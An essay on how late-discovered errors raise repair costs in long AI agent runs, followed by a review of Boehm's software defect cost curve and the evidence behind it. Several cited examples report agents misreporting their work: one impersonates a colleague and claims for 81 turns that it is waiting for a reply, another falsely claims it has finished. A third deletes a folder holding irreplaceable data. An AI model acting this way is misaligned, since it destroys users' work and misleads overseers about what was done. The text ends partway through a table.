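# The cost of finding errors late in long autonomous AI runs

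## What it means to find an error late in an agent's run

An AI agent is a model, usually a large language model, that pursues a goal by using tools. It runs a command or clicks a button, reads the result, and chooses the next action. Agents now work for hundreds of steps with nobody watching, so a mistake near the start can go unnoticed until the end.

*Failure as a Process* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026), a study of coding agents that work through a command line, describes an agent that had to build a website inside a repository. A repository is a project folder whose history the program git tracks. At step 2, the agent ran a command to move into that folder. The command failed without printing anything, and the agent carried on as though it had worked, writing every page of the site in the wrong place. The first sign of the error came at step 23, when git reported that the folder was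 not a repository.

If the agent had checked its location at step 3, it could have fixed the mistake with one more command. At step 23, the work needed is harder to estimate. If the pages are good, someone can move them, but if they rely on files that exist only in the repository, the agent must rewrite some of them. Does a mistake take more work to repair when it is found late, and if so, how much more, and what does the difference depend on? Software engineers have an old answer for software projects, a curve on which the work of fixing a defect rises steeply with each project phase it survives. Whether an agent's run follows the same pattern is partly a matter of measurement, but simple arithmetic already answers some of the question.

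### Steps, errors and delay

A run, which many papers call a trajectory, is the full sequence of an agent's steps on one task, from the instruction to the final result. A step is one turn of the agent: a piece of reasoning, an action, and the result it observes. Steps are a convenient but crude measure of a run's length. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) lists others, including tokens (the word fragments a model reads and writes), elapsed time, and changes to outside systems. In the paper's main example, an agent in a simulated company had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, where to find a repository. It renamed the account it was using "Alex Turner", sent the question to somebody else, and reported for the remaining 81 turns that it was waiting for a reply. The run took 98 actions and 22 minutes, but the damage came from the only two changes it made to outside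 systems.

The originating error is the earliest wrong step whose consequences reach the failure. Research groups use different names for it, and their definitions differ a little. Zhao and colleagues use hindsight to label the decisive error, the one that determines the eventual failure, which need not be the first error in the run. Rahman, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable*, mark the first mistake, the earliest step that was wrong on the evidence the agent had at the time. A run can still succeed after a first mistake. Wang and colleagues record an origin, the earliest candidate fault whose consequences reach the final failure. Hu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *CUA-Recovery*, a test of how agents that operate desktop software recover from errors, identify a root cause, the earliest action that the agent does not undo and without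 which the task was still solvable.

Discovery delay is the number of steps between the original error and its detection. In the website run it was 21 steps. Hu and colleagues measure something similar, the "error horizon", which is the number of steps from the root cause to the first step where the error is explicit in the record. Its median was 17 steps. In one of their runs, the model Kimi K3 had to place the user's usual restaurant order. It failed to open the order history at step 3, but the error became explicit only at step 43, when the agent falsely reported that it had finished. An explicit error can still go unnoticed, so the error horizon will usually be shorter than the discovery delay when nobody checks the work from outside.

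### Where the cost comes from

When an error is found late in an agent's run, someone has to trace it to the original mistake. The agent then has to discard, redo or change the work that depended on that mistake (called rework), and someone has to check that the repair holds. The run may also have had outside effects that no repair within the run can undo.

An error is easy to locate when the agent notices it at once, because it came from the step just taken. If the failure appears only at step 90, any of up to 90 steps could be the origin. Rahman and colleagues asked six strong models to find the first mistake in long runs. The best of them picked the right step in 26.8% of software-engineering runs and 32.3% of computer-use runs, and accuracy fell as runs grew longer. *TRAJDEBUG* (2026) suggests one reason. Its annotators marked 381 errors in 50 failed runs, nearly eight per run, but each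 run had only one critical error, and the agents later repaired more than half of the errors. Longer runs contain more of these noncritical errors, which can be mistaken for the critical one. The search takes minutes of a person's time if a person reads the run, and tokens if a model does.

An error's origin can also be found by testing instead of reading. If the system kept a saved state (a stored copy of the conversation and files) after every step, and if some test can tell a good state from a bad one, then testing the middle state and halving the interval each time finds the origin among 90 steps in seven tests. The second condition is harder to meet, since the lack of such a test is often why the error stayed hidden.

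Rework can be measured in steps, tokens, energy or elapsed time, and the choice of unit matters. *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?* (Bai, Huang and colleagues, 2026) followed eight models through software repairs in a framework that resends the whole conversation to the model every round. Input tokens made up most of the cost, even with caching, the discount that providers give on text they have already processed. *Repeating Work Can Lower Energy per Successful Goal in LLM Agents* (Panigrahy, Abkin and colleagues, 2026) divides the energy of all runs, including failed ones, by the number of runs that finish correctly. If S is the energy used before the failure, R the expected energy of the recovery and p its chance of success, the expected energy per correct result is (S + R)/p. S therefore adds more to the total when recovery is less likely to work, and S is larger when the failure comes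 late.

Repairing one error can break other parts of an agent's work, so that work needs to be tested again after a repair. Cuadron and Gupta (2026), in *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)*, gave ten coding agents chains of 20 programming requests, each starting from the code the previous one left. In one arm, agents were told after each failed request that verification had failed, and had one attempt at repair. More chains ended with working code, but the repairs added 47 to 294 model calls per chain, and the share of chains in which a previously passing test broke rose by 3 to 9 percentage points.

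Effects outside the run cannot all be measured in the same unit. Rahman and colleagues describe an agent that ran out of disk space while building a project and cleared the largest folder it could find. The benchmark scored the run as solved, but the folder had held the only copy of a long experiment, and weeks of computation were lost. *From Faulty Memories to Corrected Actions* (2026), which proposes a method for redoing only the steps that relied on a faulty memory, states that rollback repairs the agent's own records but cannot undo an irreversible external effect. Early discovery matters most for these effects because it can prevent the action altogether.

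### A worked example

Take a made-up run of 100 steps with an error at step 10. Let D be the discovery delay and s the share of the steps taken since the error that depend on it. Assume that redoing a step costs as much as doing it the first time, and that the agent redoes each step only once. The rework, in steps, is then

R = 1 + s × D

where the 1 stands for the wrong step itself. If someone finds the error at step 12, D is 2; at step 90, D is 80.

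| Share of later steps that depend on the error | Steps redone, discovery at step 12 | Steps redone, discovery at step 90 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1 |
| One tenth | 1.2 | 9 |
| Half | 2 | 41 |
| All | 3 | 81 |

If half of the later steps depend on the error, the late find requires about 20 times as much rework as the early one, for a delay 40 times as long. If all of them do, it requires 27 times as much. If nothing depends on the error, as with a misspelled heading in a document that no later step reads, the delay adds no rework.

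R never exceeds 1 + D, because the agent can only redo steps it has taken, and it takes D steps between the error and its discovery. The share s need not stay constant. If the error is in a file that the agent first uses at step 60, rework stays near zero until then and afterwards grows faster than the delay for a while, but R still cannot exceed 1 + D.

All this assumes that someone knows which steps depend on the error. If nobody does, the safe course is to return to a saved state from before step 10 and redo all 81 steps, however many actually depend on the error. Tracking dependence also saves less than one might hope. Retinraj (2026), in *When Facts Change, Which Decisions Break?*, recorded which data each of an agent's decisions had read and, when a fact changed, used that record to repair only the dependent decisions. With one model, every plan was correct, as with full recomputation,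 but the estimated total cost was only 4.0% lower. With another, 84.8% of plans were correct, against 99.6% for full recomputation. The workflows were simple and explicit, so the saving might differ in a long and messy run.

The work needed to fix a late error also depends on whether any step is redone more than once. *Dude, Where's My State?* (2026) counts the calculations needed to rebuild a missing result from the results it depends on. The most heavily branching cases took 45 calculations on average when the procedure stored each rebuilt result for reuse. Without reuse they took about 11 billion, because the procedure repeatedly recalculated shared inputs.

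The number of tokens reread grows faster than the number of steps redone. Suppose that each step adds 1,000 tokens to the conversation and that the model rereads all of it before every step. Redoing steps 10 to 12 from a saved state then means rereading 30,000 tokens. Redoing steps 10 to 90 means rereading nearly 4 million, which is 132 times as many tokens for 27 times as many steps. *The Harness Effect* (Ali, Novik and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the AI company Writer, gives the general formula: over k steps, the reread history comes to about k(k − 1)/2 times the tokens that each step adds. It puts the price of cached text at roughly a tenth of the normal rate. Caching alone therefore lowers the cost of rereading, but that cost still grows quadratically with the number of steps. Shortening the history during the run can make the growth nearly linear.

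The cost of an error, in any unit, grows faster than the delay in finding it only if something multiplies, such as the number of agents that depend on the bad result. If every affected agent passes the result to one more agent every 20 steps, 16 agents hold it after 80 steps, and each has its own rework. Users and outside systems that take up the result can multiply in the same way, and it is harder to retract the result from them. Diagnosis can also multiply the cost, because each wrong guess at the error's origin can waste a full repair. Suppose a guess is right half the time after a short delay and one time in ten after a delay 40 times as long. The expected number of repairs then rises from 2 to 10. If half of the later steps depend on the error, the rework rises from 4 steps to 410, about a hundredfold. These success rates are invented, but the judges were also less accurate on longer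 runs.

### The chance of a run without errors

Another calculation common in discussions of long runs is easy to mistake for a cost curve. If a task needs N steps and each independently comes out right with probability p, all of them come out right with probability p^N. Wang and colleagues note that at p = 0.99 this falls below one half at 69 steps. At 100 steps it is 37%.

That figure is the chance that a run has no errors. The formula doesn't account for when an error happened, when someone found it, or how much depended on it, so the figure for the made-up run above is 37% whether someone finds the error at step 12 or step 90.

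In Cuadron and Gupta's chains of requests, agents failed 3 to 6% of requests, and this rate did not fall as a chain went on. At those rates, p^N predicts a 29 to 54% chance of getting through 20 requests without a failure. This is close to the share of chains in which every request passed at its own step and no working test ever broke, which averaged 39% over the ten models. The formula does not predict the share of chains whose final code passed every test, which averaged 51%, because the agents in some chains repaired earlier damage. Recovery is common in other settings as well. Zhao and colleagues found that 71% of the successful runs they examined contained at least one error from which the agent recovered, and p^N would count all of those runs as failures.

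The assumption that errors are independent also fails. Rahman and colleagues compared the steps after a wrong step with the steps after a right one and found that errors tend to follow errors. Because errors cluster, the formula underestimates the chance of a clean run. Suppose one step in a hundred is wrong on average, but wrong steps come in blocks of five. A block then starts about once in 500 steps, and a 100-step run stays clean 82% of the time instead of 37%, though the runs that do go wrong contain more errors on average.

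One can put checking into the formula. *Where Does Agent Reliability Come From?* (2026) gives each step a check that flags a true error with probability c and repairs a flagged error with probability r, but that also flags a correct step with probability f and damages it with probability b. The chance that a step ends up right becomes

p′ = p(1 − fb) + (1 − p)cr

and the check helps only if (1 − p)cr is larger than pfb. Some invented numbers show how narrow the margin can be. Take p = 0.99, c = 0.8, r = 0.75 and b = 0.1. With false alarms on 5% of correct steps, the chance of getting through 100 steps rises from 37% to 41%. With false alarms on 10% it drops to 25%, and the agent would do better with no check at all. The model also assumes that a correction comes before the error can spread, so the discovery delay in it is always zero.

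Wang and colleagues account for the delay in finding an error with a model of three states: clean, contaminated and irreversibly failed. At each step, a clean run becomes contaminated with probability 0.03, and a contaminated run either fails irreversibly with probability 0.05 or returns to clean with probability r. After 100 steps, about 10% of runs have avoided failure when r is 0, compared with about 60% when r is 0.25. A contaminated spell lasts 20 steps on average in the first case and a little over 3 in the second, and each extra step is another chance to fail irreversibly. The probabilities are illustrative, and the model leaves out rework, so a run that returns to clean after 20 contaminated steps doesn't have to redo any of them.

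## Boehm's curve and the data behind it

The idea that errors cost more to fix when they are found late is older than AI agents. Barry Boehm, an engineer at the American defense contractor TRW, published an early version of it in a 1976 paper, and his 1981 book *Software Engineering Economics* contains the curve that made it famous. The horizontal axis lists the phases of a software project in order: requirements (writing down what the software must do), design, coding, testing and delivery. The vertical axis gives the relative cost of fixing a requirements error in each phase. On large projects, fixing one in the last phase costs about 100 times as much as fixing it in the first.

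Boehm had data from four organizations. O'Reilly's *How Much Architecting Is Enough?*, an excerpt from a later book about the evidence for software practices, lists them as IBM, the telephone company GTE, TRW itself and Bell Labs' Safeguard project. Their studies found fairly consistently that a change after delivery cost about 100 times as much as one in the requirements phase, though the ratio was nearer 5 to 1 for small systems.

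The figures in between depend on the version of the chart. A NASA team that drew on the 1981 book gave the relative cost as 1 in requirements, 5 in design, 10 in coding and 50 in testing. *Are Delayed Issues Harder to Resolve?* (Menzies, Nichols and colleagues, 2016) traces the literature on the curve, tests it on 171 projects and reproduces two of Boehm's charts. One shows a 40-fold rise by acceptance testing, when users try the software before they accept it. The other shows a 100-fold rise before delivery on larger projects.

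### Why a late fix should cost more

In *Seven Basic Principles of Software Engineering*, Boehm (1983) attributed the rise to the work a project accumulates. A team that corrects a requirements error during coding or testing must also rework and retest the design, code, documentation and training material it has produced since. Menzies and colleagues quote an example from the programming author Steve McConnell, in which changing one sentence in the requirements can mean changing hundreds of lines of code, dozens of test cases and many pages of the user's manual.

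This is the rework formula for the made-up agent run, R = 1 + s × D, applied to a project. D is now the hours worked since the error, and s is the share of those hours that depends on the faulty sentence. Suppose that correcting the sentence at once takes one hour, and that by delivery the team has worked another 1,000 hours, a tenth of which depend on it. The late fix then takes 101 hours. A quick early fix and a large project are therefore enough to produce a ratio of about 100 to 1, even if the time to fix an error grows no faster than the work does. A small project has a lower ratio because it has less to redo. The shape of the curve is even harder to interpret because its axis counts phases. A line that looks exponential against phases could be nearly straight against hours worked.

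Boehm added that on large projects most errors enter before coding starts, and that many requirements errors are ambiguities that look like definite statements. If a contract asks for a "real-time response", the customer and the programmers can understand it differently for months. He proposed replacing such phrases with testable requirements, such as an answer within two seconds.

Much practical advice depends on how steep the curve is. Extreme Programming, a method from the 1990s, has teams build only what they need now and leave decisions as late as possible. O'Reilly's *Does the Cost of Fixing Software Increase over the Project Life Cycle?* recounts that the method's inventor, Kent Beck, called a flat cost curve its technical premise and accepted that a steep one would make it impossible. If the curve is steep, a team should spend heavily on requirements and design reviews before writing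 any code.

Boehm later softened the claim. Boehm and Basili (2001), in *Software Defect Reduction Top 10 List*, still put it first, but wrote that a fix after delivery is "often" 100 times more expensive. They added "often" because small, noncritical systems had shown a ratio closer to 5 to 1, and because good architecture could lower the ratio even on large critical systems by confining most fixes to small, self-contained modules. Their example was CCPDS-R, a million-line missile-defense system that Walker Royce had described in a book. On that project, Menzies and colleagues report, a design change took about twice the effort of a change to code or tests, and the cost of a fix rose only slowly through coding and testing, which means the architects had made s small in the formula.

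### Nine sources with project data

Menzies and colleagues followed the citations for the curve back through papers, websites and blog posts. Nearly all led to Boehm's 1981 book or his related work. Four popular texts, with more than 14,500 citations between them, took their evidence from that book.

The search ended with nine sources with data from real projects. Four were the 1970s studies that Boehm used. The others were a 1995 report on repair costs at Nortel, a 1998 report on projects at Hughes Aircraft, a 2002 experiment that fitted regression lines to the cost of localization errors, a 2004 NASA paper, and a 2007 survey of 19 organizations with the highest rating for process maturity. Several support a steep rise in cost. The Nortel report, for instance, gives an exponential increase in the cost of patching software in the field compared with fixing it in system test.

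Very little of this can be rechecked. The 1970s studies did not publish their data points, and Menzies and colleagues could not tell whether "cost" in the GTE and TRW papers meant hours of work or money. The Hughes report covers more than 66,000 defects, but its tables are partly obscured. The parts they could read suggested that cost need not rise exponentially, or even rise at every phase. Yet IfSQ's *Catching defects during testing is 10 times more expensive* lists the Hughes report among its sources for a tenfold rise.

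The highest estimates come from a NASA paper, *Error Cost Escalation Through the Project Life Cycle* (2004). Stecklein, Dabney and colleagues estimated that fixing a requirements error costs 3 to 8 times as much in design as in the requirements phase, 7 to 16 times as much in manufacturing, 21 to 78 times as much in integration and testing, and 29 to more than 1,500 times as much in operation. They used three methods, one of them based on a hypothetical project, and assumed a system that combines hardware and software, such as a large spacecraft, a military aircraft or a small communications satellite. Changing a finished satellite is expensive for reasons that have little to do with code. The top of their range for operation is also more than 50 times the bottom.

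Stecklein and colleagues also collected nine sets of ratios from earlier literature, which they presented as the results of studies. Menzies and colleagues looked up what lay behind each of them:

| What lay behind the figures | Requirements | Design | Code | Test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boehm's 1981 book, with data from several projects | 1 | 5 | 10 | 50 |
| Unknown, as the bibliography has no entry for the source | 1 | 3 | 5 | 37 |
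| Extrapolation from defect counts in one project | 1 | 3 | 7 | 51 |
| Fictitious example | – | 5 | 33 | 75 |
| Fictitious example, same work | – | – | 10 | 40 |
| Fictitious example, same work | – | – | 10 | 40 |
| Fictitious example, another work | 1 | 20 | 45 | 250 |
| Nothing given | 1 | 10 | 100 | 1,000 |
| Pen-and-paper exercise | – | 5 | – | 50 |

Only the first row is based on real cost data. A reader could easily mistake the 50, 37, 51 and 50 in the last column for four measurements that agree.

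The figures from industry workshops have a similar weakness. At online workshops held by Forrest Shull and colleagues, participants from Toshiba and IBM reported that on large projects a defect cost 137 and 117 times as much to fix after delivery as early in the project, but they did not provide the underlying data. Shull also reported that at NASA's Johnson Space Center, where Stecklein worked, certain kinds of noncritical defect took an average of 1.2 hours to fix early in a project and 1.5 hours late, a rise of a quarter. Both results could be right, since the first covers large projects after delivery and the second covers only noncritical defects. But quoting only the 137 is badly misleading about the cost of an ordinary late defect.

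### The IBM institute and the missing study

Some of the most widely repeated ratios are credited to IBM. Synopsys, which sells security-testing tools, says the "Systems Sciences Institute at IBM" reported that a bug costs six times as much when found in implementation instead of design, and up to 15 times as much when found in testing. Many other articles credit the same institute.

The French software consultant Laurent Bossavit tried to find the study and, in a note titled *Rubric*, traced the figures to a textbook by Roger Pressman, who gave the cost of correcting a design error as 1 during design, 6.5 just before testing, 15 during testing and 60 to 100 after release. Pressman cites course notes from 1981 for a class on software inspections. The institute did exist, as a training program for IBM's employees in Los Angeles, and had changed its name before 1982. Bossavit concluded that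 any project data behind the ratios date from 1981 at the latest and possibly from as early as 1967, and that nobody should cite them as an IBM study. In 2021 the programmer Hillel Wayne said, in remarks that Slashdot picked up, that the study doesn't exist, which is a fair description.

Bossavit had already made a broader case in his self-published 2012 book, *The Leprechauns of Software Engineering*. The reviewer Scott Duncan summarizes these leprechauns as claims that the profession treats as established facts although only anecdotes support them. One of Bossavit's main examples is the claim that defects cost more to fix the later they are found. According to TechWell's *What Does It Really Cost to Fix a Software Defect?*, Bossavit argues that the evidence for Boehm's curve falls short of any reasonable standard of research, that Boehm misrepresented the few studies he cited, and that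 one of those studies found a ratio of 2 to 1 in the opposite direction.

The weak numbers have been used to argue for spending on verification. In *Rocket science and big money*, Bossavit examined a claim by NASA's software verification unit that every dollar spent on the unit returned $83. The calculation assumed that fixes grow more expensive with each phase, until a fix in the field costs on average 200 times as much as one made during requirements. Estimates of that kind can justify almost any amount of early checking. Many programmers believe in the curve too. When Menzies and colleagues asked professional programmers about 11 supposed laws of software engineering, the programmers agreed most strongly that requirements errors cost most to fix in production and least early on.

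Bossavit's work concerns sources, and a claim with bad sources can still be true. Morgan (2018), in *Bossavit's Leprechauns book*, a message to a system safety mailing list, objected that "not true" and "not proven" mean different things, and that properly controlled trials in software engineering are difficult and expensive. This seems right. Bossavit's findings remove the reason to believe in any particular ratio, such as 15 or 100, but they don't count against the mechanism that Boehm and McConnell described. Under that mechanism, the cost of an error depends on how much later work rests on it, so one should expect the ratio to vary from project to project anyway.

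### Fixed costs and difficult defects

Even careful records could show the cost per defect rising in later stages when repairs had become no harder. Jones (2021) gives an example in *Software Quality Metrics* in which every stage of testing needs 16.5 hours to write test cases and 9.9 hours to run them, and every defect takes 5 hours to repair. In the version published by CERM Academy, the first stage finds 50 defects at a total cost of $418.75 each. Later stages divide the same testing hours among fewer defects. A stage that found only one would average 31.4 hours per defect, compared with 5.5 hours in the first stage.

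With Jones's numbers, this effect can't produce a ratio much above 6 to 1, but it can with larger fixed costs. If a system test takes about 550 hours to prepare and run and finds one defect, that defect appears to cost 100 times as much as one from Jones's first stage. The old papers do not define cost clearly, so it is impossible to tell how much of Boehm's curve comes from this effect. The team does pay for those hours, but fixing defects sooner would not save them if it had to run the system test anyway.

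Defects found late may also be the ones that are harder to fix at any stage. A crash that happens every time a program starts will be found on the first day and is usually easy to trace. One that happens once a week can survive several rounds of testing, and it will take longer to repair whenever someone finds it. Late discovery and high cost would then go together without one causing the other.

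### The best evidence for a rise

Among studies with modern and reasonably complete records, the clearest support for Boehm's curve comes from Japan. In *Analyzing Factors of Defect Correction Effort in a Multi-Vendor Information System Development*, Matsumura, Monden and colleagues studied 978 defects in a system of about 330,000 lines that several companies built in sequential phases. Defects found in coding and unit testing took an average of 1.70 hours to correct, while those found in system testing took 8.29 hours, 4.88 times as long. A defect found two phases after it was introduced took 4.44 times as long to correct as one found in the same phase, but a delay of one phase made almost no difference. Only 33 defects were found in system testing, and the median correction time across the whole project was one hour.

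Some of their figures partly answer the objection that defects found late may simply be harder ones. Errors from the detailed design took 2.74 hours when found in coding and unit testing and 5.50 hours when found in integration testing, so the time doubled. For coding errors, the same delay added only about a quarter. The project also had 11 defects that the developers found late because the test environment was not ready. These defects were not necessarily hard to find, yet they took 7.55 hours on average, more than three times the project's mean. The sample is small, and defects that need a full test environment may well be complicated. But they are about the closest example in these records of a delay caused by something other than the defects themselves.

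Matsumura and colleagues left out requirements errors and requirements changes, which the project handled separately, so their ratio of nearly 5 omits the errors whose cost Boehm expected to rise most steeply. Research on systems engineering has found larger effects for early decisions. *Relative impact of early versus late design decisions in systems development* reports that teams revised more than half of the decisions made in the concept phase, and that discovering a bad one late multiplied the rework by more than 10.

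When critics began to attack the curve, McConnell (2001) defended it. Modern projects work in short cycles instead of one long sequence, but he argued that code, tests and documentation depend on the requirements in either case. He also saw no sign in industry data that the curve had flattened. The dependence on requirements is hard to dispute, but the amount of work a misunderstanding can affect depends on the length of the cycle. A team that delivers every two weeks and shows the result to its customer has at most two weeks of work based on a misunderstanding.

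An average over all defects may also be misleading. Boehm and Basili estimated that about 80% of avoidable rework comes from 20% of the defects. If so, a defect in that 20% causes on average 16 times as much avoidable rework as one of the others. They blamed much of this rework on hastily specified requirements and on designs that covered only the normal case, which teams then had to restructure to handle exceptions. On such a project, most late defects could cost as little to fix as the noncritical ones at Johnson Space Center, while a few cost as much as the curve predicts.

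The curve's hundredfold ratio is most believable for defects found after release. Engineers then have to work out from users' complaints what went wrong on machines they can't inspect and distribute a corrected version to every site, while the defect goes on doing damage. Boehm and Basili cite an analysis of nine large IBM products in which about 0.3% of the defects caused about 90% of the downtime. The ratios from Toshiba and IBM compare early defects with defects found after delivery, and the Nortel report compares system test with the field. None of these sources gives enough detail to confirm the size of the effect, but no one has produced contrary data for that phase, since the test on 171 projects that Menzies and colleagues ran covers only the work before delivery. Boehm's charts also predict that the cost of a fix rises 40 or 100 times before delivery, and ordinary project records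 are enough to check that.

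## A test of the curve on 171 software projects

Menzies and colleagues looked for the 40- to 100-fold rise on Boehm's charts in the records of 171 projects from 2006 to 2014 and did not find it. They use the name "delayed issue effect" for the claim that an issue takes much more effort to resolve the longer it stays in a system. Their 2017 study in *Empirical Software Engineering* was, to their knowledge, the largest test of the claim. Its figures do not show that late errors take no extra effort to fix, though readers can easily take the study as proof of that.

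### How the teams recorded errors

All the projects used the Team Software Process, a method of planning and tracking work from the Software Engineering Institute (SEI) at Carnegie Mellon University. Developers time every task with a stopwatch program, review their own work against a checklist of their usual mistakes, and then have colleagues inspect it. A trained coach checks the records before they go to the SEI. By November 2014 the SEI's database held 212 projects and 47,376 defect logs. Menzies and colleagues dropped 41 projects that had too few defects and analyzed the remaining 171. The median project had six people, lasted about two months and produced 4,200 lines of code. Many projects built banking systems or online shops, and some built medical devices or aviation software.

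Two of the four authors worked for the SEI, and one of them, William Nichols, had been closely involved with many of the projects. It is unclear which result these ties would favor, because a steep curve would help sell a method built around early reviews, while a flat one could be taken as evidence that the method worked.

Whoever fixed a defect logged the phase in which it entered the product ("injection") and the phase in which the team removed it ("removal"). Teams that worked in increments repeated all the phases for each increment. The discovery delay is therefore counted in phases, and a short project can go through several in a week.

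An error counted as a defect only if it outlasted the task in which it was made. A programmer who noticed a mistake while still writing the code fixed it without logging it. The study therefore has no data on errors caught at once, which take the least effort to fix, and every ratio in it starts from the first review.

Menzies and colleagues calculated the time per defect by dividing a session's total working time by the number of defects removed in it. If three people spend half an hour in a design inspection and find nine defects, each defect counts as ten minutes. The developers also logged their own estimates of the minutes each defect took, but those estimates leave out meetings and running tests.

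### What the records show

The table gives the median time per defect in minutes, followed by the 90th percentile (nine in ten defects took no longer than this). In unit test, developers test their own piece of the program. In integration test, the team combines the pieces, and in system test it tests the whole program.

| Phase that caught the error | Requirements errors | Design errors | Coding errors |
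|---|---|---|---|
| First review of the same work | 13; 42 | 11; 37 | 10; 35 |
| Code inspection | 13; 45 | 9; 33 | 10; 32 |
| Unit test | 10; 40 | 11; 41 | 12; 45 |
| Integration test | 33; 95 | 17; 75 | 14; 58 |
| System test | 24; 126 | 13; 40 | 13; 47 |
| Acceptance test | – | 14; 44 | 16; 60 |

For requirements errors, the median repair time rose from 13 minutes in requirements review to 33 in integration test and 24 in system test. For coding errors, it rose from 10 minutes in code review to 13 in system test. Times for the slowest repairs rose more, but at most threefold, from 42 to 126 minutes for requirements errors. Errors from the planning phase took 8 minutes in requirements review and 24 in unit test, the only difference that passed the study's statistical test. Boehm's curve would have predicted hundreds of minutes for some of these figures.

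Menzies and colleagues defined the "very much more" in the claim strictly, requiring the time in a phase to exceed the total time in all the phases before it. Boehm's series of 1, 5, 10 and 50 meets this condition, since the first three add up to only 16. A steady tenfold rise over six phases does not, because the first five phases add up to about 15 times the time in the first. The rise would have to be about 29-fold to qualify. A team could therefore spend ten times as long on its late errors and still show no delayed issue effect under this definition. Oddly, the planning errors do meet it, because they took 24 minutes in unit test and 8 plus 11 minutes in the phases before it.

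The researchers used a ranking procedure called Scott-Knott to decide which differences in repair time were real. For coding errors, for example, it starts with the repair times grouped by the phase that caught the errors. It then splits the list of groups in two where the averages of the two parts differ most. The split stands only if resampling shows, with 99% confidence, that chance alone would not produce such a gap, and if a random defect from the slower part takes longer to fix than a random one from the faster part at least 60% of the time. If the split stands, the procedure repeats the search within each part. Groups that it never separates share a rank. In the whole study, it separated only the planning errors that reached unit test.

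Even 13 minutes and 33 minutes were not significantly different, because the times vary so much. For requirements errors in system test, the median time was 24 minutes, and the middle half of the times spanned 108 minutes. When data are that spread out, failing to find a significant difference is weak evidence that none exists. Menzies and colleagues headed their results "Delayed Issues are not Harder to Resolve", which is a stronger claim than the test supports.

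The medians suggest a small rise. Ten of them cover errors that came from requirements, design, coding or the work before the project and that reached integration, system or acceptance test. Each is 10% to 154% higher than the median for the first phase that caught errors of the same origin. Several are compared with the same first-phase median, so the ten results are not independent, but random noise would probably have put a few of them below it. The data therefore rule out an exponential rise on projects like these, but they are compatible with late errors taking perhaps one and a half times as long.

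### What the test could miss

Rare, very long repairs barely affect the ranking test. Suppose that 19 late defects in 20 take as long to fix as early ones, and that the twentieth takes a thousand times as long. The average late defect then takes about 50 times as long as an early one. But a random late defect takes longer than a random early one only 52.5% of the time, so the test would treat the difference as too small to matter, and the 90th percentile would barely move. Menzies and colleagues argue that unusually long repairs would appear in the upper percentiles if they were common. That is true, but even a few very long repairs can make up most of a team's total repair time.

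The time measure also distorts the comparison in two directions. As in Jones's testing example, a long test that finds few defects makes late repairs look slow. The authors acknowledge this, and it makes the absence of a steep rise more convincing. However, early reviews consist mostly of reading, and the time per defect includes that reading, which makes early repairs look slow too. If a repair takes 1 minute early and 10 minutes late, the ratio is 10 to 1, but with 9 minutes of searching added to each, it falls to 1.9 to 1. The combined figure is the right one for a manager who wants to know how long it takes to find and fix an error in each phase. It hides most of the growth in repair work, which is what the rework formula describes.

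The programmer Hillel Wayne also objected, in the newsletter Computer Things, that all the projects used the same heavyweight process, the Team Software Process. The paper gives two answers that do not fit well together. It first argues that the process is only a better way to log work and could not have eliminated a widespread problem. Later it describes the process as designed mainly to reduce risk, and disclaims any conclusion about teams that work differently. The second answer seems better, because these teams reviewed each product as soon as they made it and removed 44% of their defects before anyone wrote code. On the median project, they also had only about two months to build on a mistake.

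According to the paper's list, only 36 of the 171 projects logged work from requirements through to system test, and 59 began with detailed design, after somebody else had settled the requirements. The evidence on late requirements errors, the kind Boehm's curve is about, therefore comes from a small part of the sample. The researchers looked for a steep rise in subsets of the data, but the two largest subsets had 17 and 12 projects, too few to show whether there was one. The records also stop at delivery, but the old charts show a large rise before that point.

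Menzies and colleagues offer several explanations for what they found. The effect may be a relic of the punch-card era, it may be intermittent, or it may occur only in very large systems. Modern methods and tools that make old code easier to change may have weakened it. They present these as hypotheses, and their data cannot show which are correct.

### Steep, mild and flat curves

The time needed to fix an error could grow at many rates between Boehm's curve and a flat line, though the dispute is often framed as a choice between those two. The table below starts with an error that takes 10 minutes to fix when someone finds it one phase later, and shows the fix time after longer delays under four invented rules.

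| Phases between error and discovery | Flat | Square root of the delay | In proportion to the delay | Doubling with each phase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 2 | 10 | 14 | 20 | 20 |
| 4 | 10 | 20 | 40 | 80 |
| 6 | 10 | 24 | 60 | 320 |

Only the last column is exponential. Under the rework formula, cost can at most grow in proportion to the work done since the error. It would follow the square-root column if the share of later work that depends on an error shrank as the delay grew.

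Derek Jones, a compiler writer who reanalyzes software project data (not the Jones whose testing example appeared earlier), found a similarly mild curve in data from CESAW, an SEI study of what automatic code checkers cost and save. Shape of Code's *Increase in defect fixing costs with distance from original mistake* plots the repair times of 7,000 defects from one project in the study, number 615, against the number of phases between mistake and discovery. Repair time grew roughly with the square root of that distance, so an error found four phases late took about twice as long to fix as one found one phase late.

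According to Shape of Code, Jones simplified the analysis by deciding which sub-phases belonged to which phase and treating every step from one phase to the next as equally long. Jones thinks a more careful model might change the shape of the curve but would probably keep the upward trend. Project 615 was also unusual. Its developers recorded every small mistake because the software was safety-critical, and many of these mistakes took less than five minutes to fix. In *The CESAW dataset* (Jones and Nichols, 2021), Nichols adds that the project was an end-to-end development with a lot of requirements work, whereas most teams receive their requirements and mainly write code.

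The full CESAW report, by Nichols, McHale and colleagues (2018), in *Composing Effective Software Security Assurance Workflows*, allows a more direct comparison with the 171 projects. It covers 35 projects in three organizations that used the same Team Software Process. But it uses the minutes that developers logged for each defect, where Menzies and colleagues divided up whole sessions, and it gives averages by phase of origin. These are the averages for an avionics company and a maker of business software, with the number of defects in parentheses:

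| Phase that caught the error | Avionics, design errors | Avionics, coding errors | Business software, design errors | Business software, coding errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First review of the same work | 6.1 (1,118) | 4.9 (2,135) | 5.8 (1,070) | 4.3 (1,204) |
| Code inspection | 17.9 (262) | 6.8 (7,722) | 9.0 (220) | 5.0 (2,160) |
| Unit test | 37.2 (524) | 21.4 (1,179) | 28.4 (246) | 10.9 (230) |
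| System test | – | – | 56.0 (20) | 36.5 (27) |

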